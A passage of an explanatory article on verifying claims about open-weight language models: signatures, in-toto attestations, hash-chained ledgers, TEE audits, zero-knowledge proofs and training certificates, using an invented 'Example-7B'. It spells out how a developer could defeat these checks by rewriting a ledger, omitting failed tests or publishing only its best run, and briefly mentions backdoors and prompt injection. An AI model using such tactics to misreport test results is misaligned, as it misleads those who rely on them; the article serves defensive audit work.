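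A checksum on the fake page would have matched the fake files, and the attackers could have signed those files with their own account. A signature would have protected only readers who required it to be OpenAI's, and those readers would probably have noticed the wrong account name anyway. Signing is likely to help more when a program checks the signatures, because a company can set its systems to reject any model not signed by an approved identity.

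A thief who steals a traditional long-lived signing key can sign models in secret until the developer notices and withdraws the key. With Sigstore, the developer has no long-lived key to steal, so a thief would target the login account instead. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for every account that signs, but it cannot check whether a publisher has turned it on.

A valid signature can also cover the wrong files, as it would have if IplanRio had signed the test files that it says it published by mistake. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, partly because an insider could alter it before publication. A developer that did this and checked the signature again just before release would notice if the files it was about to publish were not the ones it had signed. Early signing doesn't protect against interference with the training itself. Meiklejohn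 and colleagues cite reports that ByteDance fired an intern for such interference, and Google's own guarantee depends on the training infrastructure not being compromised.

None of the checks in the table can detect a made-up score, and signing a separate statement about the test result would not change that. As Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the checks also don't extend to a quantised or fine-tuned copy, whose digest differs from the original's.

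### How many models are signed

Adoption of signing is uneven. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it claims in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that this made it the first major hub to do so. A badge on the model's page marks the signed versions. In NVIDIA's example, readers verify a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but the reader still has to trust that NVIDIA got it from Meta.

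NVIDIA's instructions don't use Sigstore's public log. The reader downloads the certificate from the same NVIDIA service that provides the models, so someone who controlled that service could replace both. A checksum on the model's page has the same problem, but it is less serious here because a reader who saved the certificate earlier would notice the change. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification program itself, in case someone has published a fake under a similar name.

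Google's model hub Kaggle was still experimenting with signing in July 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle automatically signs each model at upload, using the uploader's identity on the hub. This removes nearly all the work for developers, which is probably necessary to get most models signed. However, anyone who can upload to an account can also get a valid signature in its name, so a leaked upload token might be enough to get one.

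The figure of under 2% for Hugging Face comes from research published in 2023 and 2024, including *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). It covers an older method, in which publishers sign each change to a repository with keys they manage themselves, and excludes OMS signatures, which developers can upload like any other file. IBM says it signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face with OMS, though its documentation still describes the feature as experimental.

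The history of ordinary software suggests that a hub's rules matter more than the quality of the signing tools. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare Maven Central, which distributes Java software and requires all publishers to sign, with PyPI, which made the same kind of signature optional. Few PyPI publishers signed, many of the signatures could not be verified, and PyPI dropped the option in 2023 (its current system uses Sigstore). Hugging Face also makes signing optional.

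Project lead Mihai Maruseac said in OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that model signing still needed adoption by hubs, by frameworks such as PyTorch, and by programs such as Ollama that download models in the background. Much of that work remained by July 2026. He hopes that frameworks will eventually check the signature whenever they load a model and stop if the check fails. Until then, readers have to run the check themselves, and signing rates don't measure how many do. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* that people may set up awkward tools incorrectly or skip verification.

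### Does a signature make a bad model look good?

Critics worry that readers will take a valid signature as a sign of quality. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, customers received malicious code inside software with a valid signature. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, argues that the signature helped the code go undetected for months. He concludes that users should scan models for malicious code as well as verify their signatures. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells such a scanner, but it also helped to design OMS, so it has no obvious reason to understate the value of signatures.

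Designers of signing systems mostly agree with the critics about what a signature means. Sigstore says that, under normal operation, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in with a particular identity at a particular time. It doesn't show that the signer had any right to use the account, or that the model is good. Sigstore sums this up as "not everything that's signed is secure". PyPI tells users that a signed statement shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it". CoSAI adds that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

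Promotional material is less careful. NVIDIA's diagram labels a model that passes verification as trusted, and Google writes that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", provided that nobody has compromised the training systems. A reader who sees a "signed" badge is more likely to have read something like this than a threat model. The critics are therefore right about how people may read the badge, but that is a reason to label it better, not to stop signing. A badge with the signer's name, such as "signed by NVIDIA", would at least lead readers to ask whether NVIDIA made the model.

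Signatures also make it harder for a developer to disown a false claim. Under CoSAI's approach, readers first decide whose statements they trust, then trust that party less if a statement proves false. If outsiders reran Example-7B's coding benchmark and got 60%, a developer that had signed the model card could not claim that an intruder had entered the 81% score.

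## Attestation certificates and security ledgers

The developer's signature on Example-7B's model card protects the card's text, but a program deciding whether to install the model can't easily find the safety claim in that text or tell which files it refers to. An attestation solves this by stating one claim about specific files in a form that programs can read.

SLSA, an industry framework for securing the production of software, explains the difference in SLSA's *Software attestations*. A signature on a file conveys a single piece of information, and the signer and the reader have to agree beforehand on what it is. It might mean "we made this file" or "this file is fit for use". In an attestation the signer writes the claim out, and the signature "only denotes who created the attestation". Several parties can also make claims about the same file. A university could publish signed test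 results for Example-7B a year after its release without changing the developer's files or asking permission. (Some processors sign reports about the programs they run, which people also call attestations, but these work differently.)

### The parts of an in-toto attestation

SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, an open-source project. An in-toto attestation has four parts: the subject (the files that the claim is about), the type of claim, the content of the claim, and the signature. The format already has a type for test results, and in-toto's maintainers give an example for ordinary software in a guest post for SLSA (2023). Example-7B's developer could adapt it like this, with invented digests and shortened type names:

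```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "model-00001-of-00002.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "1d84…06be" } },
    { "name": "model-00002-of-00002.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "b2f9…8e53" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "safety-tests.jsonl",
        "digest": { "sha256": "03be…914a" } }
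    ],
    "passedTests": [ "safety-0001", …, "safety-2000" ],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The signature goes in an outer envelope around this text. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the signature covers the message's declared type as well as its content, so an attacker can't present the signed bytes as another kind of message.

The subject contains the digests of the two weight files. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, names are optional and files are matched only by digest, so the attestation applies to a renamed copy but not to a different file with the same name. If an entry has digests from several hash functions, a match on any one of them is enough. A reader should therefore decide beforehand which functions to accept, and leave out MD5. The developer in this example has listed only the weights, so a reader with a different chat template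 would still get a match, even though the template can change the model's answers.

The "configuration" field identifies the file of test prompts by its digest, which doesn't reveal the prompts but lets anyone who obtains them later confirm that they are the same ones. The format has no separate fields for the temperature or for what counts as a failure. It suits ordinary software tests, which usually give the same result every time, but a language model can pass a safety test on one attempt and fail it on the next.

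A reader verifies the attestation much like a signed manifest, by checking the signature and the files' digests. These checks show that whoever holds the developer's key made this claim about these exact bytes, but not whether the claim is true. If 37 of the 2,000 tests failed and the developer moved them to the "passedTests" list before signing, both checks would still succeed, as they would for a made-up coding score.

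Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates* (2026), a draft guide for software companies, describes two independent checks on a signed claim. The signature establishes only who made the claim. The reader then applies their own policy to decide whether to accept it.

### Questions to ask about a certificate

Example-7B's release note calls its attestation a certificate. Anyone with a signing key can issue one, though many people associate the word with official approval. The table compares the developer's own certificate with one that a company might get under an accredited scheme, in which a national accreditation body (such as UKAS in the United Kingdom) checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.

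| Question | Example-7B's certificate | Certificate under an accredited scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed it? | The developer | A certification body, usually for a fee from the developer |
| What did the signer see? | Possibly everything, but the note doesn't say | Whatever the audit covered, often a sample of records |
| Against which standard? | The developer's own unpublished tests | A published standard |
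| Does an outside body accredit the signer? | No | Yes, and it can withdraw the accreditation |
| When does it expire? | The note gives no date | On a stated date, often after three years with yearly checks |
| Can anyone revoke it? | Only the developer, which need not tell anyone | The certification body, which readers can ask about its current status |

The accredited certificate is stronger on nearly every row, mainly because the certifier can lose its business by signing things it hasn't checked. But a reader still has to check what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify that Example-7B's developer has sensible procedures for testing models without running any of the 2,000 tests. For a claim about the model itself, the reader needs a certificate or test report that identifies the model, preferably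 by digest.

Sigstore's 10-minute limit applies to the signing key, not the claim, and an in-toto statement has no standard field for when the claim goes out of date. Attested Delivery suggests that the reader set an age limit for test results and reject any that exceed it, so that nobody can reuse a stale one.

SLSA's *Verification summary* also describes a format for a party that examines evidence on other people's behalf. The verifier signs a statement of who checked the files, when, against which policy, and whether they passed. The producer can keep the underlying evidence confidential. SLSA designed this for checks on how companies build software, but a similar arrangement could help with private safety tests. An outside laboratory could examine Example-7B's 2,000 prompts and the model's answers, then sign a summary that doesn't disclose them. Readers would have to trust the laboratory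 instead of the developer. SLSA also requires readers to accept only particular combinations of signer and verifier, since otherwise the developer could sign a summary and name the laboratory as the verifier.

### A signed score for a model nobody can download

CSOAI, a London company that tests AI systems, signs its results but avoids calling them certificates. Its *council-safe* (2026) describes a detector the company built for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its rules. The page links to three signed cards, one for each test, with accuracies of 0.4789, 1.0 and 0.0.

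CSOAI deserves some credit for publishing these numbers and promising to keep the zero on the page. The first score is for detecting jailbreaks, the detector's whole purpose, and random guessing would do about as well if the task is to answer yes or no. CSOAI writes that each of its cards "is not an approval, a rating, or a safety guarantee", and the page ends with the words "Measurement, not certification". CSOAI also states on its GitHub profile that it is not a notified body, the European Union's term for an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

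However, the repository contains no weights. A reader can verify that CSOAI signed the score but can't download the detector from the repository and rerun it, which removes the main advantage of an open-weight release. Hugging Face labels all three scores as self-reported, and that label is a better guide to how far to trust them than the signatures are.

Cards labelled "signed" also need to be checked. *GSPC* (2026), CSOAI's description of its wider testing service, reports that the company searched most of its storage and found 11,929 signed cards, of which 7,994 had a valid signature. Only 335 were live on its website and could be verified there. Few organisations would publish such a count, but it means that a third of the cards labelled as signed had no valid signature.

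SZL Holdings is similarly modest about some of its evidence. Its *receipted unsloth* (2026) reports that one small model passed 5 out of 5 and 6 out of 6 checks on a "tiny owner gate", and that the result holds for that gate only. SZL Holdings' *SZL Forge 1.5B ReceiptAgent* states that its signed receipts cover the weights in safetensors format but not the copies converted for programs such as llama.cpp.

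### How a hash-chained ledger works

An attestation records one claim, and a ledger is supposed to preserve a whole history of events. Example-7B's has 340 entries. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, the digest for that entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where H and ‖ mean the same as in Rekor's Merkle tree and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each digest depends on every entry up to that point. If an intruder changes entry 200 and nothing else, its digest changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break.

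The ledger's owner can repair the break. Suppose entry 200 records a failed safety test and the developer deletes it. The old entry 201 takes its place, with the new digest

h′₂₀₀ = H(h₁₉₉ ‖ e₂₀₁),

and the developer recomputes the 139 digests after it in the same way. A laptop can do all 140 in well under a thousandth of a second. The new chain is perfectly consistent, and the developer can add a harmless entry at the end to bring the total back to 340. Signing each entry doesn't prevent this, because the developer has the key and can sign the new versions.

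The deletion can be detected only if someone outside the developer's control already has a digest from entry 200 or later. Suppose the developer sent h₂₅₀ to a customer in March and deleted entry 200 in May. When the customer recomputes the chain in June, the 250th digest is different, and no rearrangement of the entries will reproduce the old one. A digest from before the deleted entry, such as h₁₅₀, doesn't help, because the deletion leaves it unchanged. Entries 251 to 340 remain unprotected until the developer sends a later digest to someone outside its control.

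The developer could give digests to customers, or publish them in a newspaper or a public log such as Rekor. This is known as anchoring. Attested Delivery warns that in Rekor's first version, the time of an entry comes from the log's own clock, which outsiders can't verify. In the second version, a separate authority signs the time.

CSOAI has combined 319 of its records into a Merkle tree and submitted the root to Rekor and to OpenTimestamps, a service that records digests in the Bitcoin blockchain. None of the identifiers in this tree match those of CSOAI's 335 signed cards. CSOAI points this out and warns against claiming that the root includes the cards. A reader who sees a valid signature on a card and the Bitcoin record on the same page could easily assume that the record covers the card.

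The Example-7B note mentions only that the ledger is hash-chained. Without a digest held by an outside party, the chain offers some protection against an intruder but almost none against the developer.

### Events that never enter the ledger

Anchoring fixes the entries already in the ledger, but the owner still chooses what to enter. If the developer ran 2,300 safety tests and entered only the 2,000 that went well, the chain would have no gap, because the other 300 were never part of it. The developer could also write all 340 entries the night before the release and lodge the last digest the next morning. The digest would show that the entries existed by then, but not that they were written when the events happened.

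A developer can make it riskier to omit test results by recording each run in the ledger before it starts. The entry contains the test file's digest and a notice that a numbered run is starting, and the developer then gives the latest digest in the hash chain to an outside party. If run 17 is recorded but no result appears, a reader can ask what happened to it. This doesn't catch a secret trial run before the official one.

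Falcons.ai's *Model Card — distilbert/distilgpt2/model.safetensors* (2026) gives an example of a ledger-like record in a real release. The company's Model Surgeon software packaged distilgpt2, a small and fairly old language model, with a signed in-toto log of its history. The log records only the loading of the original file, with no conversion. Yet Hugging Face detects a GGUF file in the package, which is a different format from the original. There may be an innocent reason, such as the software not counting an export as an operation. But a valid signature can't show whether the log is complete, because it covers only the operations that the software recorded.

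Falcons.ai is open about how little it tested. The card lists one form of validation, "tissue imaging", as "not run". The card also presents the package as the kind of record that the EU's AI Act requires in technical documentation, but calls this "evidence, not legal advice". The package includes a signature verifier, but a careful reader would get the verifier and the expected key from elsewhere.

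Ledger checks can also flag honest corrections as mismatches. SZL Holdings' *Don’t read the claims. Re-hash the evidence* (2026) is a web page that recomputes the digests of SZL Forge's evidence files in the reader's browser. A signed receipt from July 2026 contains the digest of one file, an index of mathematical formulas. SZL Holdings later found that the index overstated the status of some formulas. It downgraded one, and then 64 more whose entries cited theorems that did not exist in its library of formal proofs. It kept the old receipt unchanged as a historical record, so the page now shows a mismatch for the corrected file.

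The corrected file fails the check, although the original, with its wrong labels, would have passed. SZL Holdings has to explain in a note that the failure comes from a correction and not tampering, and the company also admits that no receipt covers the new version. A second signed receipt linked to the first would be better because readers could verify both versions and see what had changed.

The same page marks some inputs, such as training data, as "not packaged" because they stay on the owner's computer. SZL Holdings has published the expected digests of these files, but readers can't check them without the files.

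### Digests of unpublished evidence

Publishing a file's digest while keeping the file private commits the author to the file's contents. The author cannot swap in a different file without detection, and can reveal the original later to prove what it contained. Researchers can use this to keep test questions from leaking into training data, and companies to protect trade secrets.

A bare digest may not keep a short file secret. Suppose Example-7B's developer commits to a file that contains only the number of failed tests. There are 2,001 possibilities, from 0 to 2,000, and anyone can compute the digest of each and see which one matches. The standard remedy is to put a long random value r in front of the message m and publish

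c = H(r ‖ m).

The developer later reveals both r and m, and readers recompute c. Until then, guessing m is useless without r.

Commitment without disclosure is central to *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026). The system, built by Schelpe's company, Corbenic AI, stores solutions to families of problems and reapplies them to new inputs. Schelpe claims 180 correct answers out of 180 for each of four open-weight models, without the model generating any text. The title applies only to kinds of problems the system has already solved and stored, and Schelpe accepts that the leading commercial models are much better at solving new kinds.

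The report deliberately omits the system's architecture, algorithms and configuration. Instead, a public list gives the SHA-256 digests of 41 result files. Corbenic AI will show the files only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who signs can check that the files haven't changed since the report came out, which would reveal whether an author had rewritten the results after criticism.

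Nobody else can tell from the 41 digests whether the files contain real or invented results. The digests came out with the report, after the experiments were over, so Schelpe could have run an experiment ten times and committed only to the best outcome, and the list would not reveal it. There is no evidence that he did so. Committing to the test plan before the first run would have been much more informative. Depending on its terms, the agreement may also prevent a reader who signs it and finds a problem from telling anyone.

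Schelpe also offers a free public website where visitors can send problems to the system. This is more useful to an ordinary reader than the digests, because visitors can check whether the answers are right and whether they stay the same when a problem is repeated. It is weaker evidence for the claim that the model generated no tokens, because the company's own server produces the displayed token count and visitors can't see what runs behind the page. They also can't use the website to confirm most of the controls in the report, such as the one in which the system solved nothing after the researchers emptied its memory.

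### Checking claims before deployment

Signed claims are most useful to an organisation that installs many models and wants to apply the same rules to each. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate", a program that examines every model, dataset or software package before it enters a trusted system. Developers would sign in-toto claims about how they trained a model, including the data, code, software versions and random seeds. A second set of claims would cover the release's file formats, any embedded code, malware scan results, a summary of evaluations and the permissions the model needs.

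The gate first checks that the files are in an approved format and enforces safe loading. It verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the files for malicious code. For a high-risk model, it can also use reports from other security tools, such as an alert that the model's code tried to contact an unknown server. It then allows the model in, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records each decision.

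Tan and colleagues describe a case in which a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and suggests fixes, such as repackaging the weights in a safer format. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows suspicious activity, the gate blocks the model. No human has to notice that the certificate is missing. A policy that requires a particular attestation catches an omission that a ledger can't, because the policy specifies what must be present. Attested Delivery's design goes further and blocks the release whenever a required attestation is missing.

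The gate can check some claims directly. For example, if a developer states that a release contains no executable code, the scanner can look for it. For a claim like "2,000 tests, 0 failures", the gate can only confirm who signed the claim and which files it covers. A company that cares about safety tests should therefore set its policy to require a result from a signer it has reason to trust, and not accept one from Example-7B's developer just because the signature is valid.

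Tan and colleagues' paper is a four-page proposal with no results yet. They plan to test the gate on malicious packages, harmful files from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors (bad behaviour that a rare trigger sets off), though they acknowledge that scanning files alone can't reliably detect backdoors. They also plan to count how often the gate stops harmless models. This could be the harder problem in practice, because so few developers publish signed claims that a strict gate might quarantine most of the models a team wants to use, and the team would soon start asking for exceptions.

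The records could still be useful when a claim turns out to be false. If outsiders showed that Example-7B had failed some of its safety tests, a company with a gate could search its records for the model's digest and find every system that had admitted it.

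## Proving that a test was run as stated

Example-7B's developer could have signed the claim "2,000 tests, 0 failures" without running the tests. The most ambitious cryptographic methods try to tie the evidence to the computation itself. In one, the processor signs a report of the program it ran. Another uses a mathematical proof that particular weights produced particular answers.

### Hardware attestation step by step

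A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program and signs a report identifying the program it loaded. Even the machine's owner can't read or change the program's memory from outside. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and some of NVIDIA's newer GPUs support them too.

The signed report lets someone elsewhere check what a TEE is running, a procedure known as remote attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic report as

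σ = Sign(H(code), nonce),

where the nonce is a random number that the person checking has just chosen. The signing key stays inside the chip, and readers verify the signature with a public key from the chip's maker. For Example-7B's coding score, the procedure could go like this:

1. The developer publishes the source code of the harness. A reader builds the program and computes its digest, which is the expected measurement.
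2. The developer starts the harness inside a TEE. The processor computes the digest of the program it has loaded, which is the actual measurement.
3. The harness loads the weights and the 500 tasks, and computes a digest of each.
4. The reader sends a nonce.
5. The harness runs the tasks, scores the answers, and passes the result, the digests and the nonce to the processor. The processor adds the measurement and signs everything.
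6. The reader checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the measurement is the expected one, that the nonce is their own, and that the weights' digest matches their downloaded copy. Only then do they look at the score.

If the developer had edited the harness to add 20 points, the measurement would be different. If it had tested a stronger model, the digest of the weights would not match. If it had reused an old report, the nonce would be wrong.

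The processor measures only the program, which computes the other digests. A program written to deceive could therefore report one model's digest while testing another. To rule this out, the reader has to inspect the source code or rely on someone who has.

### A prototype for safety benchmarks

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions in advance. The protocol has three steps:

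- **Prepare.** A TEE receives the encrypted model, makes a quantised copy, and signs a statement that links the two digests. This step is optional, and is useful when the full model doesn't fit in the TEE that will run the tests.
- **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. The tests run in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side can't alter the report. The TEE signs the overall result together with the digests of the model and the tests, and publishes the report in a public log.
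- **Inference.** A user sends a prompt to a TEE that runs the model. The TEE first checks that the model's digest matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed link to the audit result.

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts each from the benchmarks MMLU, XSum (which tests summarization) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to get harmful answers). They compared the enclave with an ordinary processor and with a GPU that ran the model at 16-bit precision.

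| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Isolation slowed the model by only about 10%, but the enclave needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. In total, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the added cost of the enclave.

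This may still be affordable for short answers. If Example-7B's 2,000 safety answers were 200 tokens each, the prototype would take about 60 hours and cost $23, compared with 33 minutes and 48 cents on the GPU. But a coding benchmark with 500 tasks of 20,000 tokens each would take a single enclave about 63 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with TEE support could cut the overhead to as little as five times.

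The attested scores are also for the 4-bit copy. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the 7.5-point gap on MMLU to the lower precision and a different context size. The signed link between the two digests shows that one model came from the other, but not that they perform equally well.

### Certifying weights that the developer keeps private

If a company keeps its program or weights private, a customer can confirm only that a file with a certain digest is running in a TEE. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate proposal despite the similar title, addresses this problem with a public audit program that examines the private file inside a TEE and signs the file's digest together with the verdict.

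For a language model, the audit program might measure resistance to prompt injection, in which text from an outside source causes the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Later, an open-source server in another TEE would compute the digest of the weights it loads and include it in a signed report. If that digest matches the one from the audit, the customer knows how the model on the server scored without receiving the weights.

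The audit report needs no nonce, because it describes a finished computation and many people can use it. It stays valid until the chip maker withdraws approval of the firmware that produced it, for example after finding a security flaw. Someone then has to run the audit again.

Imamura only sketches how the approach would apply to model weights. Imamura's prototype checked Python scripts for syntax errors and security problems, and it covered producing the signed report but not the customer's side. Schnabl and colleagues' experiment is a year older but better evidence that the approach works for language models.

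### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. It needs no special processor. The developer first commits to the weights by publishing a digest or a similar value, then runs the test and publishes a proof that the committed weights produce the stated score.

Checking a computation can be far cheaper than repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, so suppose the developer claims that AB = C for three matrices with n rows and n columns. Working out AB in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The reader can instead pick a random vector r and check whether

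A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 3n². For n = 4,096 this means 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and C is wrong, a random r misses the error with a probability of at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, which cover the whole model and don't require the reader to have the matrices.

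South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration for test scores. For each question xᵢ, the developer publishes the model's answer f(xᵢ), a proof, and the digest of the weights H(W). The digest has to be the same every time, so the developer can't switch to a stronger model for the hard questions. The developer can publish all these proofs as a bundle, or combine them into a single claim such as

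( Π, H(W), (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer and N is the number of questions. The proof Π shows that the individual proofs are valid and that the average error is right. A bundle reveals the model's answers, which lets readers look for other problems, such as lower accuracy on some groups of people. The combined proof can hide them.

South and colleagues tested only small models, including nanoGPT, a language model that they ran on a sample of programming problems, and classifiers for handwritten digits. Every token a language model generates needs its own proof in their system. To avoid delays, they suggest "predict, then prove", in which the model answers immediately and the developer produces the proofs later, many at a time.

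### Proof times in 2025 and 2026

Generating proofs for language models was still very slow in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B with the zkLLM system, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. For another system, it cites about 2,646 seconds per token on LLaMA-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to generate a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify it. It also proposes a much faster method that reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step.

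Proving time depends heavily on hardware and software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a system running on 32 processor threads took 104 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, with only 16 tokens of text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof for Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and it costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

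Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would gradually leak private weights, but that doesn't matter for an open-weight model. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. FlashProve's default proof covers a single token, whereas Sable's covers a whole reply.

Both systems prove the results of an integer version of the model. Floating-point results can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes together, so there is no single exact answer to prove. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores may differ less. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark.

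Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a proof about an integer version doesn't describe the model that customers use. Song instead checks random samples of the original floating-point computation and allows for rounding. This check is looser than an exact proof about the integer version, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The largest model for which Song reports a full proof time has 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took 450 seconds.

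### What the reader still has to trust

Anyone who relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to trust the chip maker, which controls the keys behind every signature. Schnabl and colleagues note that the parties could repeat an audit on several makers' hardware and let each reader choose which report to believe, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then expose the private weights or questions. Researchers have broken the protections of several TEEs, sometimes with cheap equipment and physical access to the machine, so it matters who hosts the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, though readers still need correct verification software.

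Neither method can correct a faulty harness. If HELM had tested Pythia in a TEE, the undeserved score of zero would have come with a valid signature. A proof of a model's answers may also not cover the scoring. Sable could prove what Example-7B wrote for each coding task, but someone would still have to run the programs to see whether they worked.

The proof also doesn't cover the choice of test. If Example-7B's 2,000 safety prompts were all harmless requests, such as requests for soup recipes, an attested run could accurately show 0 failures. Imamura leaves whoever relies on a verdict to decide its value under their own policy.

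A developer can also mislead readers by publishing only its best run. Suppose it runs the coding benchmark ten times in a TEE with different prompts and temperatures. Nine runs score between 72% and 78%, one scores 81%, and the developer publishes only the 81% run. The signature, measurement and digests for that run are all correct, so every check a reader carries out will pass even though the published score is misleading.

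Imamura calls this selective disclosure and recommends that readers specify the test configuration they require instead of accepting the developer's choice. This stops the developer from picking the prompt that gives the best result, but the developer can still run the required configuration repeatedly until a run does well by chance.

The remedy is to register each run before it starts. A developer could do this in a ledger, but in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the harness itself can record the run and the digest of the weights in a public log, and start only after it gets a receipt from the log. Readers can confirm this behavior from the TEE's measurement of the harness. Anyone who searched the log for Example-7B's digest would find ten entries but only one published result, and could ask the developer about the other nine runs.

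The developer could still run the test privately outside the TEE and register a run only after finding a random seed that gives 81%. Having someone else supply the seed prevents this, and Sable already derives its seed from a number the client supplies. The developer could also change one weight slightly before each attempt, so that a search for the final model's digest misses the earlier runs. Readers would then have to search by the developer's identity. Private trials of different prompts would still go undetected, as they would with a ledger.

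### Whether the test was in the training data

A test run exactly as stated is still misleading if the model saw the answers during training. This problem, called contamination, occurs before any of the records above begin. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a certificate for the training run itself.

One system adds an entry to a signed hash chain for every update to the model. Each entry contains digests of the training data in that update and fingerprints of the weights before and after it. To make a fingerprint with little computation, the system multiplies each block of weights by a fixed matrix, which produces a much smaller block, and computes a digest of the result. It then repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded changes.

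Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. With 1% of updates checked, the system detected nearly all data substitutions large enough to poison a model. Smaller cheats have better odds. If the repeated updates were the only safeguard, the chance of catching at least one of k dishonest updates would be

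1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 95% for 300 updates but only about 10% for ten.

A reader of an open-weight release could use the certificate to check that the benchmark tasks were not in the training data, even if the developer never publishes that data. However, the practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers, which is a weaker basis for trust than a TEE. The developer also has to use the system from the start of training. If Example-7B began as somebody else's model, a certificate for its later training would not cover the original model's training data. A check for exact passages may also miss paraphrased test questions.

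### Are proofs worth having when the weights are open?

South and colleagues designed their method for private models, whose scores outsiders can't otherwise check. But anyone can download Example-7B and rerun the test, so a proof may seem pointless.

For a public benchmark with fairly short answers, this objection is mostly right. If Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions using 4,096 tokens for each, proving the answers one by one at Sable's speed would take about 13 hours. The reader would then have to download 66 GiB of proofs, about as much data as the weights, and spend 2.6 hours verifying them on one processor core. By Solberg's ratio, the GPU that made the proofs could recompute all the tokens in less than 20 minutes. A reader who reruns the test can also change the questions, which a proof doesn't allow. The proofs would mainly help people who don't have a suitable GPU.

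Proofs are easier to justify when a run is too expensive to repeat. Nearly all the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined had results from only one organisation, so many scores may never be checked by a second run. A TEE report is small and quick to verify, and thousands of readers could check the same one. However, the most expensive runs often involve models that need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues found that the TEEs available in 2025 didn't support multi-GPU setups. Tests of agents are also harder to prove because they may depend on outside tools, and Song's system, for example, doesn't verify what those tools return.

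Proofs also help people who use an open-weight model on someone else's servers. A hosting company can save money by serving a quantised or smaller model under the same name, and its customers see only the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim "bound" if people can later establish which system it was about. A safety result for Example-7B is bound for someone who has the tested files, but not for a hosting company's customer who has only the model's name.

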